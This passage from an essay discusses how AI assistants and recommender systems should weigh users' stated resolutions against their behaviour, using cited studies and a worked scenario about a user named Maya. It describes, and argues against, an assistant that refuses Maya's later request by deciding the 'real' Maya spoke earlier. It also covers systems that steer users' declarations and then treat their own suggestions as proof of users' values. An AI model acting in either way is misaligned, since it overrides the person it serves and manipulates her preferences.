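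Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, came closer to asking about aims. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When the participants arranged a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The researchers deliberately excluded people without this gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the interviews can't show how common it is. The participants also made no commitment about their own reading by choosing news for somebody else. They blamed the gap on the algorithm, but that is a claim about causes and may be only partly true.

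Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, offer a compromise, in which a user types a request and the system combines it with her behaviour. In essence, each film or post receives the score

engagement score + w × fit with the request

where w is the weight of the request. Suppose Maya asks for things that will help her wind down. A thriller has an engagement score of 0.9 and fits her request at 0.1, while a gardening programme has scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If w is 0.5, the thriller wins by 0.95 to 0.85. If w is 1, the gardening programme wins by 1.3 to 1.0.

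In a trial, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd found it much easier to express what they wanted than with ordinary filters, rating the ease 6.2 out of 7 against 3.2. They were also more satisfied with the recommendations, and liked about as many of them as before. But platforms usually set such weights by testing versions on different users and keeping the one that performs best. If "best" means time spent on the site, Maya's request will count only as far as it is good for business. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users set the weight themselves, and mention that a request could work as a filter instead. A filter suits a commitment better, because Maya asked for an hour a day with no exception for very engaging content.

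### Sorting statements wrongly

The sorting rule depends on how well a model can tell causal reports from declarations, which none of these studies tested. A related task gives some idea of the difficulty. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short statements from people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Two people who independently labelled a sample by the values it expressed had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model and a human scored 0.55. Sorting values into many categories is probably harder than telling a causal report from a declaration, but statements like "I'm a night owl" or "I treat all candidates alike" could be just as hard to classify.

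The two mistakes do different kinds of harm. If the assistant takes a resolution for a description, it ignores what Maya has decided. Taking a description for a resolution may make the description true. Suppose she says "I'm a night owl" with a sigh, and the assistant moves her reminders to midnight and saves the best videos for last. A month later she is more of a night owl than before, and her records seem to confirm that the assistant interpreted her correctly.

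Better classifiers would help, but showing Maya the result may help more. If the assistant replies, "I've set your limit to one hour," she can correct any mistake at once. The assistant should also start with actions that are easy to undo. The same applies to words that people use differently. Almost half of the statements that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed asked for truthfulness, but some of the writers wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views.

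### Declarations the system prompted

An assistant can also influence the declarations it then follows. In the apple study, Blair and colleagues report that the model's suggestions led several participants to revise their idea of respect. They regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But the participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so some of the system's extra accuracy could have come from moving them towards definitions it had suggested. The comparison can't separate this effect from understanding them better.

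Edelman and colleagues warn generally that systems can take their own suggestions as proof of a user's values. After a long conversation, it may be hard to tell what she would have said unprompted from what she accepted. The same thing can happen without conversation. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the evidence suggests the recommender then learned from this behaviour as if it revealed their tastes. The platform became more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign.

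A suggestion differs from a planted answer like those in the Lund experiments. If the assistant proposes a limit of an hour a day and Maya knowingly agrees, she has committed herself, just as if a friend had proposed it. But her agreement is poor evidence that she wanted a limit beforehand, and the assistant shouldn't cite it as proof of having understood her.

The assistant can distinguish the two by recording who first proposed each aim. It can also ask an open question, such as "What would you like your evenings to be like?", before suggesting anything. These precautions matter more if the company behind the assistant gains from a particular answer. If a video service tells Maya that most people find two hours a healthy limit, and she says two hours sounds fine, someone with no stake in the answer should ask her again without mentioning a number.

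### The "real" Maya

At eleven o'clock, Maya tells the assistant to turn the feed back on. The assistant could reason that the real Maya spoke at breakfast, that the person holding the phone is merely tired, and that refusing her respects her. The sorting rule may seem to encourage this reasoning, because it gives her declaration an authority that her behaviour lacks.

But the same authority lets her withdraw the declaration, so the assistant, like her flatmate, should do as she now asks while she is capable of deciding. The assistant can first ask whether she is changing the limit or making an exception. If she had arranged for a ten-minute delay before any change takes effect, the assistant could apply it, since she chose the delay to help her keep to the limit and can still have the feed when it ends.

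An assistant should take more care when it relies on what Maya "would endorse on reflection" than when it relies on what she has said, because it does the reflecting for her. Its designers may sincerely believe that nobody who thought about it would choose three hours of gossip. Suppose Maya says she has had a dreadful year and intends to spend every evening in December watching rubbish. This is as much a declaration as her one-hour limit. The assistant may mention her sleep once if it would have mentioned the drawbacks of the limit as readily. If it accepts her resolutions to watch less but keeps asking her to reconsider her resolution to watch more, it is applying its designers' view of how she should spend her evenings.
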